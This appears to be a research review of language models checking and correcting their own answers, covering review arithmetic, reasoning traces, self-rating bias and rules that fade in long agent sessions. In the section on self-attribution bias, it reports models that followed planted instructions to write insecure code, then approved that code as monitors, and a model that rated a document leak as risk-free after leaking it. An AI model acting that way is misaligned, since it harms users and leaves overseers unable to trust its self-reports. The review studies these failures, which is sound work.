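Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right (*p* = 0.8). When it reviews them, it catches 8 of the 20 wrong answers (*d* = 0.4) and fixes 4 of those (*r* = 0.5). If its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, it also flags 4 of the 80 right answers and makes 2 of them wrong, for a net gain of two points. If the rate is 15 percent, it still fixes 4 wrong answers, but it flags 12 right ones and makes 6 of them wrong, for a net loss of two points.

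The formula uses one value of *r* for all flagged answers, but questions a model got wrong are probably harder than those it got right. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses separate rates for repairing a wrong answer and breaking a right one. In a test on molecular formulas, 22 percent of claims were wrong at first. The checker caught 82 percent of these errors, and the model fixed 97 percent of the caught errors when given the correct value. These rates predict a remaining error rate of 4.5 percent, close to the 4 percent observed. Without the correct value, the repair rate would be near zero for obscure facts the model had never learned, however well it detected the errors.

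Tao and colleagues measured detection and repair separately on MalAlgoQA. Models changed wrong answers between about 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors, but that may still be too little to improve accuracy. A model that starts at 80 percent accuracy has four right answers for every wrong one. If it changes wrong answers only three times as often as right ones, it loses accuracy even if every change to a wrong answer fixes it.

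To measure how well the models could fix their mistakes, the researchers told each one whether its answer was right, without revealing the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3 percent of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 37.2 percent. Guessing among the other three options would fix 33.3 percent. GPT-4o did no better than that, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 fixed only about 17 percent, probably because they often repeated the rejected answer. All five models still scored higher than they had with self-review, partly because they kept at least 97 percent of the answers they were told were right.

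High first-pass accuracy makes it harder for a review to help. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that a review corrects, and *g* the share of right answers that it spoils. Reitich shows that accuracy improves only if *c* is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times *g*. At 75 percent accuracy, the model must correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95 percent, the multiple is 19, so a review that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it corrects every error. A review step that used to help may therefore lower accuracy after a team moves to a better model.

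In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured these rates in up to 29 open-weight models. A second pass lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B's results on BoolQ show the effect of the base rate. The model corrected 35.0 percent of its 349 wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4 percent of its 2,921 right ones. That meant 122 answers corrected and 159 spoiled, so its accuracy fell by about one point.

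The wording of the review instruction also mattered. Zhang had 11 models review the same BoolQ answers under five instructions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral one lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch generally led models to change more right answers to wrong ones.

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, rising from 17.4 to 43.0 percent, although it changed 19.1 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Its first score is far below what this model can achieve when it writes out its working, so the second pass may mostly have made up for a poor first attempt. Huang and colleagues had found the same problem in the word-list task.

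### Tasks where self-review helps

If checking has to be easier than solving, self-review should help most where a model can test an answer against conditions stated in the question. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included an extreme case, the satisfiability problem (SAT). The model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. A typical clause is "x1, or not x2, or x3". Finding suitable values can take a long search, but checking them only means going through the clauses one at a time.

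The table compares the results on 234 SAT problems with those on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | SAT, percent right | BBEH multiple choice, percent right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 |
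| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 |

When reviewing its own answers on SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed no right answers to wrong ones. On BBEH multiple choice, it changed 12.75 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong.

Stav and colleagues did not compare review with simply asking again, so extra attempts could explain some of the gains. But extra attempts can't explain the whole pattern on SAT. If Mistral Large had ignored its first answer and tried again with the same 35 percent chance of success, it would have replaced about 65 percent of its right answers with wrong ones, but it replaced only about 6 percent. It also corrected half of its wrong answers, more than the 35 percent expected from a fresh attempt. The model must have been using its first answer, and the obvious way to do so is to check it against the clauses.

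The researchers then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each of the 23 kinds of task in BBEH for how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it needs. Average gains from self-review tended to be larger on tasks that were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on those that needed more reasoning (0.54). Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on sorting words and 12.7 points on arithmetic with times and dates, but fell by 4.3 points on recommending films and 3.4 on recognising sarcasm.

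The link with reasoning is harder to interpret because, on the open-ended part of BBEH, the first prompt told the model to answer with only the exact string or number requested, while later prompts gave it room to reason. Some of the apparent success of review may just come from the model working through the problem for the first time. This could explain why logic puzzles improved the most, by 16.2 points, even though the two judges rated their answers harder to check than those of most other tasks.

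Self-review can also make answers worse when a task has no clear standard for a right answer. In Codenames, a game where one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved, but the gain was significant for only two.

The invoicing program involves both kinds of check. The agent can tell whether it changed any file in the migrations folder by comparing the list of changed files with the rule, much like checking a clause in a SAT problem. Deciding whether the owner wanted the discount on each line or on the total is closer to guessing a film rating, because the code doesn't contain the answer. Self-review is most reliable for the first kind of check, but the owner needs it least there because a short program could do that check without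 error.

### Reflection inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models often review their own work before they answer. The text they write before the answer, called a reasoning trace, may contain a solution, then "let me check", then the same solution again or a different one. The word "wait" in a trace is only a rough sign of a real error. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a reasoning model wrote "wait" or a similar marker soon after 37.8 percent of passages that contained no error.

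*First Try Matters* (2025) studied eight models and compared each candidate answer in a trace with the one before it. More than 90 percent of reflections repeated the previous answer, right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. These shares make reflection look worse than it is, since a model whose first answer is usually right has little to correct. But the models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more errors to find.

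*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the checks that two models made after reaching an answer to a maths problem. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing their formatting. QwQ, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Most of the checks largely repeated the earlier reasoning.

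The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut off the trace after that answer, and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its approach. It reached the right answer in 43 cases. This is good evidence that the models could solve many of these problems, but it doesn't show that the prompt would help in normal use. The researchers chose only answers they knew to be wrong, so they measured the gains in the formula but not the losses, which occur when a model changes a right answer to a wrong one. Chen and colleagues also found that in a newer model, MiniMax-M2, self-checking was more common in traces that ended in a correct answer. This may mean that its checks worked better, but it is only a correlation.

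Later solutions in a trace can be worse than the first. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared first and later solutions from five open-weight models on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. In all ten combinations of model and test, later solutions replaced a right first solution with a wrong one more often than they fixed a wrong one. For Qwen3-32B on the maths problems, 13.0 percent of cases went from right to wrong and 7.1 percent from wrong to right.

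The researchers mistakenly treat figures like that 13.0 percent as the chance of changing a right answer to a wrong one. They left out every case in which both solutions were right, so the percentages are shares of the remaining cases, most of which began with a wrong answer. The true chance of changing a right answer to a wrong one could be higher or lower, depending on how many cases they left out. The published shares are still enough to calculate the chance of fixing a wrong answer, which ranges from about 1 to 8 percent, because the omitted cases all began with a right one.

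Newer models do better on at least one kind of problem. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven recent models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of letters stand for a word or phrase. All eleven models were right more often in their final answers than in the first answers in their traces, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8 percent of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9 percent of its right ones to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 50.0 to 58.4 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 4.5 to 15.9 percent, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones.

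Rebus puzzles suit self-review because a solver can check a proposed answer against the clues. Low first-pass accuracy also leaves many errors to fix and few correct answers that a review could make wrong. The first answer in the visible trace may not be the first one the model considered. GPT-5.6 Sol's recorded traces averaged only 105 characters per puzzle, too short to contain much of its reasoning.

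Even these models often noticed a problem without fixing it. Qwen 3.7 Plus identified a conflict between its answer and the clues in 77.8 percent of its traces, but made an effective revision afterwards in fewer than half of those. Guo and colleagues tried removing its earlier reasoning at that point, while keeping the puzzle and a description of the conflict. Across 60 wrong answers, the share that the model kept fell from 56.7 to 25.0 percent, but the share that it corrected rose only from 10.0 to 18.3 percent. The model usually replaced the answers it gave up with other wrong answers.

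## How well models judge answers, and why they are easier on their own

A sudoku, like a SAT problem, is easier to check than to solve. To check a completed grid, you confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are unchanged. This takes a few minutes however hard the puzzle was, whereas solving it may mean trying many digits that turn out to be wrong. A model that checks answers better than it finds them could improve its results by writing several answers and keeping one that passes its check.

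Many tasks lack an easy way to check an answer. One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but successful runs don't prove that it has none unless they cover every possible input. To judge whether an essay on the causes of a war omits something important, a reader has to know the causes, which is much of what the writer needed to know. Simple facts are similar, since someone who doesn't know when two countries signed a treaty can't tell from memory whether a given date is right.

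Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested open-weight models on both kinds of task. Checking helped more on sudoku, SAT problems and maths than on common sense, specialist knowledge or multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices. A matrix product can be checked without recomputing it, by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector and comparing the results, although the paper says there is no shortcut. On matrices this small, this only reduces the number of multiplications from 64 to 48.

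### Many answers and many checks

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had an early OpenAI model check its answers by working backwards. Suppose a question asks for the total price of three items at $1.96 each, and the model answers $5.88. The method adds that total to the question, hides the number of items and asks the model to work out the hidden number. If the model gets three, the answer earns a point. A wrong total of $7.84 would give four items, so it would earn nothing. The model wrote five candidate answers, checked each one ten times and kept the one with the most points.

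The backward check raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8 percent with a single attempt to 65.1 percent. Taking a majority vote among several attempts, with no checking, was a much better use of the extra computing and scored 78.0 percent. Adding the backward check to the vote raised this only to 78.3 percent.

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports far larger gains from far more checking. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and checked each promising one 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the answer as a formal proof and searched it for errors. The answer that passed the most checks was chosen, unless the top three had nearly equal scores and disagreed. The model then compared those three in pairs, 100 times per pair.

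| Test | One attempt | Majority vote of 200 | Best of 200 after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a competition-maths exam | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench maths | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

Checking can find a right answer that a majority vote would miss. On one AIME problem, only one of 200 attempts reached the right answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The right answer passed 98 percent of its checks, and the popular wrong one passed 36 percent. However, another wrong answer, 6, passed 76 percent and would have been chosen if the model had not happened to produce 601. Repeating a check averages out random slips but not a mistake that the model makes consistently.

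The pairwise comparisons helped because models often overlook an error until something draws attention to its location, and errors are likely where two answers disagree. Without these comparisons, the method scored 457 on MATH, slightly below the majority vote.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure would produce 130 million tokens for one AIME question, at a cost of about $650. Discarding weak candidates early cuts this to about $200, and having a cheaper model do the checks cuts it to $12. But the cheaper checker lowered the LiveBench reasoning score from 97 to 84, which removed more than half of the advantage over a vote. Each score comes from a single run, so the results could be partly luck, especially on AIME, which had only 15 questions.

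Asking a model once to check an answer was much less reliable. Zhao and colleagues asked other models to judge answers from their experiments, choosing from cases that had given Gemini trouble and so were harder than usual. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 89.6 percent of the right answers but rejected only 22.5 percent of the wrong ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, accepted every right answer and rejected 68.8 percent of the wrong ones.

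### Training models to check

If most models check poorly when asked once, we can train them to check instead of asking 50 times. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models on maths. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving problems and another copy for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right. Half of the solutions in each checking batch were wrong, so a copy could not do well by approving everything. The researchers then had each copy judge a different model's solutions.

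| Model | Verdicts right before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that when models learn to solve problems better, their checking does not improve to match. Their figures support this for the two smaller models, but in the largest model, training on solving improved checking almost as much as training on checking did. They did not test larger models, so the gap may not exist in frontier models.

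More surprisingly, copies trained only to check answers solved about as many problems as copies trained to solve them. For the 7B model, the averages were 38.4 and 38.9 percent respectively, and the copy trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the average to 40.3 percent. The extra checking phase requires more computation, and this method needs problems with known answers so that a program can determine which verdicts to reward.

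Proofs are harder to grade this way, since two correct proofs may look nothing alike. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier to find problems in proofs and added a second check on whether those problems were real, because the verifier sometimes made them up. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing its own errors before submitting a proof. The paper reports strong results in competition maths, so poor self-checking is not a fixed property of language models.

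### A model's own answers and other models' answers

To measure what a verifier contributes, Lu and colleagues imagine a solver that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. With unlimited attempts, the solver's final accuracy equals the share of accepted answers that are right. Verifier gain is this share minus the solver's original accuracy. If the solver gets a share *p* of its answers right, and the verifier accepts a share *a* of the right answers and a share *m* of the wrong ones (its miss rate), then:

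verifier gain = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*m*) − *p*

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. If a verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, 54 of the 74 accepted answers are right, or 73 percent, a gain of 13 points. If it accepts 36 of the wrong ones instead, 54 of 90 are right, which is the original 60 percent, so there is no gain. Measuring a verifier by the share of its verdicts that are right can hide this. When a solver is right 90 percent of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is also right 90 percent of the time without improving on the solver's accuracy.

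The study covered 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged answers from other models in the same family, such as another size of Qwen3, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems had higher miss rates on their own answers and those from their family, but slightly lower miss rates on answers from other families.

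Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The model may be unable to detect the errors that remain after this first check. However, most reflections in reasoning traces only repeat the answer already given.

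The advantage of judging other families may be partly unrelated to authorship. A solver that is right 90 percent of the time can gain at most ten percentage points from having its answers checked, and a strong model judging other families will often be judging weaker models, which make more mistakes and probably more obvious ones. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, but models that write similar solutions may also make the same mistakes.

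The prompt described every answer as a student's, so a model could recognize its own work only from the answer itself. To test whether authorship matters, an experiment has to keep the answer the same and change only who appears to have written it.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer was 3. When the 3 was in the user's message, the model said it was incorrect and answered 2, but when the 3 was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply there.

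Tsui defines the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's and in 20 when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open-weight non-reasoning models, and was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The models could correct many of the same errors when a user made them, so they had the necessary knowledge.

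Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. DeepSeek V3 reached the right answer 56.7 percent of the time without the word and 90.2 percent with it, close to the 90.8 percent of DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, went from 4.5 to 79.3 percent. The test used only wrong answers, so it does not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer, which is the loss in the second-look formula.

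Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes to their training data. In five ordinary training sets, the typical example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" or "hold on". In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Those texts are also much longer, and "but" doesn't always introduce a correction, so the counts alone are weak evidence. Tsui found better evidence by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which shrank its blind spot by 76 percent. Over 98 percent of the traces were not about maths, yet the improvement extended to maths problems, which suggests that the model learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more maths.

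The 64.5 percent figure applies to planted errors, many of them simple. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, so moving the error out of the model's reply didn't help with most of these mistakes. The experiment doesn't show whether the models could have caught the rest under other conditions.

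The experiment also does not show why the location of the error mattered. A model can end its own reply after a wrong answer, but it has to respond to a user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Adding "Wait" may help simply because a reply can't easily end after that word.

### Rating work in the session that produced it

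*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by always asking the model for a rating. In one condition, the model wrote some code and rated it in the same reply. In another, the user asked for the rating in the next message. In the baseline, the model rated the same code in a new conversation, with the code in the user's message.

The researchers used real software issues with tests, so they knew which code was right. They measured how often a model rated code that passed the tests above code that failed. When GPT-5 rated its own code, it did so 99 percent of the time in a new conversation, 92 percent in the next message and 89 percent in the same reply. Most of the decline came from higher ratings for the wrong code. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code as if the code were its own, the figure stayed at 99 percent.

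Across ten models, the bias toward their own work was generally strongest when a model rated work it had actually produced. Developers can easily miss this because they often test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. In one experiment, models that had followed planted instructions and written insecure code changes were five times as likely to approve those changes when the conversation presented them as the models' own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after leaking it.

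Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference. In a new conversation, average ratings out of ten usually stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed the code to the model, to another model or to nobody. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. The researchers did not test long sessions with many turns, in which an agent might have hours of its own work in the context.

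### When only the label changes

A label can still shift a judgment when there is no clear right answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. Each ingredient was a one-sentence description of a character, event, setting or style. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Since every sentence came from the list, the models could not recognise their own selections by writing style.

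Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models made better selections, and some judges gave higher scores overall. After the researchers adjusted for both differences and removed two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the remaining judges favored their own selections by an average of 0.003 points.

They then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one, truthfully or not, as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true source made no significant difference. Six judges raised scores for "own" selections and lowered them for "other" ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other" ones.

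A second experiment, on research proposals, had smaller and less consistent effects. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores, so the effect is hard to describe as simple favouritism.

These results are more consistent with those of Khullar and colleagues than they first appear. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7 percent of the range from 1 to 7, and the half-point differences that Khullar and colleagues treated as small are 5 percent of the range from 0 to 10. Both are small compared with a drop in a risk rating from 9 to 0.

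A higher rating also doesn't necessarily mean that a model corrects fewer errors. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), an "own" label raised reliability ratings by 0.10 points on a seven-point scale, but in the main comparison the models corrected every wrong answer under both labels. A shift this small matters mainly when it changes the ranking of two closely rated answers or moves an answer past an approval cutoff.

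### Which explanation fits

Models probably miss their natural errors mainly because of shared blind spots. A model that misunderstood a question when answering may misunderstand it again when checking, just as one misreading can produce both a faulty program and tests that pass it. Labels and a new conversation would not fix this. The best evidence is Tsui's experiment on natural errors, in which models still missed most of their mistakes after Tsui moved those mistakes into the user's message.

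When a model rates the same code differently in two conversations, neither shared blind spots nor a preference for familiar text can explain the difference, because the model has the same knowledge and the code is equally familiar in both. The unlabelled test by Chae and colleagues is further evidence against the familiarity explanation. Each of the ten models had recognisable tastes, and about half the time a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection. Yet judges did not favour selections that matched their own tastes. However, the models had not written the sentences themselves, so the test is weak evidence about whether they prefer their own wording.

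The difference between conversations fits better with a habit of staying consistent with earlier text. Models learn from text in which people who have just presented a solution rarely call it wrong, so a favourable rating is a likely continuation. Some direct evidence suggests that an answer's position in the conversation matters. Tsui measured how two small models' internal numbers differed when an error was in their own reply and when it was in the user's message. Subtracting the average difference while a model processed an error in its own reply made it correct more of these errors.

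In Khullar and colleagues' coding tests, this leniency was much weaker or absent when the earlier reply contained another model's code, so being in an earlier reply is not enough to explain it. The model may recognise its own work, or a favourable rating may be an especially likely continuation of text it would have written anyway. Their experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

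The habit could come from training data with few corrections, and Tsui's training experiment supports this. This explains lenient ratings less convincingly, because reasoning models have seen many corrections and still rate their own work too highly. Tsui never asked the models to check their work, so a model could fail just by not starting to check, and "Wait" was enough to make it start. Khullar and colleagues asked for a judgment every time, so their models did check their work but judged it too generously.

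### A fresh session or a different model

The experiments on ratings suggest an easy remedy, having the model review its work in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that this helps models find more errors, but Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), found much weaker evidence. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Song excluded one set of same-session reviews after an audit showed that it might not be genuine model output. The fresh session then scored 28.6 percent and the original session 27.1 percent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, but the difference was not significant.

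A fresh session could still help with real work. The errors here were planted, and models are most lenient toward work they actually produced. The fresh session also could not see the original request, so it had less information for spotting missing features. A developer can avoid this problem by giving the new session the request and the finished work without the conversation in between.

A different model also starts in a fresh session, and it may miss different errors. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original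 model reviewing itself.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. If the owner of the invoicing program is vague about how to apply the discount, a second strong model may well misread the request the same way as the first.

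## Constraints that are still in the context but stop being followed

A model can break a clearly worded constraint even while its full text is still in the context. For example, an agent may quote the owner's rule that money must be stored in whole cents, yet still store a discount as a decimal. This is a failure of adherence (acting on the rule) rather than recall (stating it on request). A tool that retrieves the rule can fix a failure of recall, but it does little for an agent that could already quote the rule.

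### Remembering a rule and following it

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested separately whether models remember a constraint and whether they follow it. At the start of each conversation, the user set one lasting constraint, such as answering in a numbered list of exactly three items. The user then asked more questions on the same topic without repeating the constraint. At turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12, the researchers copied the conversation. In one copy the model answered the next question, and in the other it listed the instructions in force, so the recall question could not remind the model of the constraint before it answered.

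Seven models gave 875 answers, of which 79 failed. In 70 of those failures (88.6 percent), the model could state the constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was still 84.4 percent when that model was excluded.

The 88.6 percent figure is hard to interpret because an answer also failed if it kept the constraint but did not do what the user had just asked. Zhu and Yuan scored the two separately in a smaller check of 70 answers. Thirty failed the combined standard, but only 13 broke the constraint, and the model could state the constraint in only three of those 13. The other ten came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually failed the recall question even when they had followed the constraint, so failing that question doesn't prove that a model had lost the constraint. In one case, Claude followed the constraint but refused to state it.

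A follow-up without Gemini gives better evidence, because a program checked the constraint alone. At turn 50, six models broke the constraint in 7 of 72 cases, and they could state it in all seven. However, five of those seven required the model to count something in its own reply. A model can remember a word limit and still miscount the words, so some of the gap between recall and adherence comes from a lack of skill.

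In the main test, there was little sign that constraints lose influence over a dozen turns. Average success was 90.9 percent at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. The decline was clearer in a pilot with longer conversations, which used three models picked to have very different scores. Between turns 20 and 50, DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 100 to 95 percent, GPT-5.4 from 92.5 to 82.5 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 47.5 to 32.5 percent. With 40 conversations at each depth, DeepSeek's drop amounts to two failures.

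### Eight formatting rules over 25 turns

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, reports a much steeper decline. The experiment covered 12 models and 4,416 trials. In each trial, an agent investigated a simulated fault in a web application. At turn 2 it read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required the agent to begin every reply with "STATUS:", include the incident number INC-08453, and end with an audit marker. Five prohibited bullet points, code blocks, markdown headings, the first person and the word "however".

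The user then kept asking the agent to continue, and at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 asked for a detailed summary of the incident. A program checked that summary against all eight rules. Nearly every combination of model, depth and set-up had 30 trials.

Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73 percent of its summaries at turn 5 but only 20 percent at turn 25, and it included the incident number every time. The table shows the four models' compliance with each rule at those two depths.

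| Model | No bullet points | No code blocks | Incident number | "STATUS:" at the start | Audit marker at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 20% | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% → 10% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 43% → 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

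The results do not support Gamage's general conclusion that prohibitions decay as the context grows while requirements persist. Most of the decay was in compliance with the rule against bullet points, and the only other large drop was in how often Mistral avoided code blocks. Compliance with the other three prohibitions never fell below 87 percent in any of these models. The models followed some requirements much less reliably. Qwen included the audit marker in only 23 to 47 percent of its summaries, depending on the depth, and Nemotron became better at including the incident number as the conversation went on.

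For the other eight models, the results show only whether a summary broke at least one rule. GPT-4o mini's summaries did in every trial at every depth, so this measure could not detect a decline. Gemma broke a rule in 2 of its 363 trials, so decay over 25 turns is not inevitable, though Gamage could not establish why Gemma was different.

The bullet-point rule may also be a bad example of a prohibition. In the policy file, it was an instruction to use only numbered lists, so it was partly a requirement. A single bullet anywhere in the summary breaks it, whereas a single mention of the incident number satisfies the incident-number rule. Gamage did not adjust for summary length. If the summaries grew longer as the investigation produced more to report, a stray bullet became more likely even if the rule had as much influence as before. The incident-number rule was also easier to follow because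 the agent could copy the number from its earlier replies.

In the experiment, two models increasingly went back to a format they favour, despite a clear rule against it. Gamage argues that bans on revealing passwords or running untrusted code should decay in the same way, but did not test any such bans.

### More turns or more text

The experiment also helps separate Robert C. Martin's two explanations, the age of a rule and the fullness of the context window. In a second version of each trial, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens describing 20 cloud-computing tools that the agent did not need. At turn 5, the added text lowered Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule from 60 to 10 percent, as large a drop as 20 more turns had caused without it. Mistral's compliance fell from 73 to 50 percent. The rule was three turns old in both versions, so its age cannot explain the difference.

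A statistical model of 4,004 trials supports the same conclusion. The number of tokens in the context predicted failure, and adding the number of turns did not improve the prediction.

But the amount of text did not explain all of the extra failures either. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, Gamage ran a third version that replaced the cloud tool descriptions with padding, 20 slightly longer descriptions of neutral monitoring tools. If only length mattered, the padding should have caused at least as many extra failures, but it accounted for 38 percent of them in Gemini and none in Llama. Gamage attributes the rest to what the cloud descriptions were about.

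The padding result makes the statistical model harder to interpret. Trials with many tokens often included the cloud tools, so the effect attributed to token count may partly come from the tools' content. The cloud tools' total effect was also modest in these two models, at 12.7 and 7.3 percentage points. Gamage did not run the padding version on Mistral or Qwen, where compliance with the bullet-point rule fell furthest.

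### When prohibitions hold and endings fail

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found almost the opposite pattern within single replies. The study borrows the idea of prospective memory from psychology, which means remembering to do something later. Mittal took 90 prompts that combined a writing task with a formatting constraint, then added a second task, such as a trivia question, an arithmetic problem or a news article to summarise. The study tested o4-mini, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

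The models followed the constraint 86 to 89 percent of the time on the original prompts. Adding a second task lowered this by 1 to 19.5 percentage points. When the added task was one arithmetic problem, compliance with instructions to end with an exact phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek and 17 in each of the other models. Compliance did not fall for bans on particular words, and it fell for a ban on commas only in DeepSeek, by 11 points. Each kind of constraint had only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough.

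Mittal suggests that a prohibition stays active because it applies at every token, whereas a required ending comes due only after the model has written hundreds of tokens about something else. In some failures, though, the model may have remembered the constraint and taken it to cover only the first task, which is a reasonable reading. One prompt asked for a rap song that finished with "Peace!" and no words after it, then asked for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song correctly and wrote the summary underneath, which counted as a failure. Another prompt asked for exactly three dog names as bullet points, and the model gave three, but its arithmetic further down contained another list. Mittal examined 187 failures in which the model had answered the second task correctly. In 169 of them, the model followed the constraint in only part of the reply, or wrote the required ending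 and kept going.

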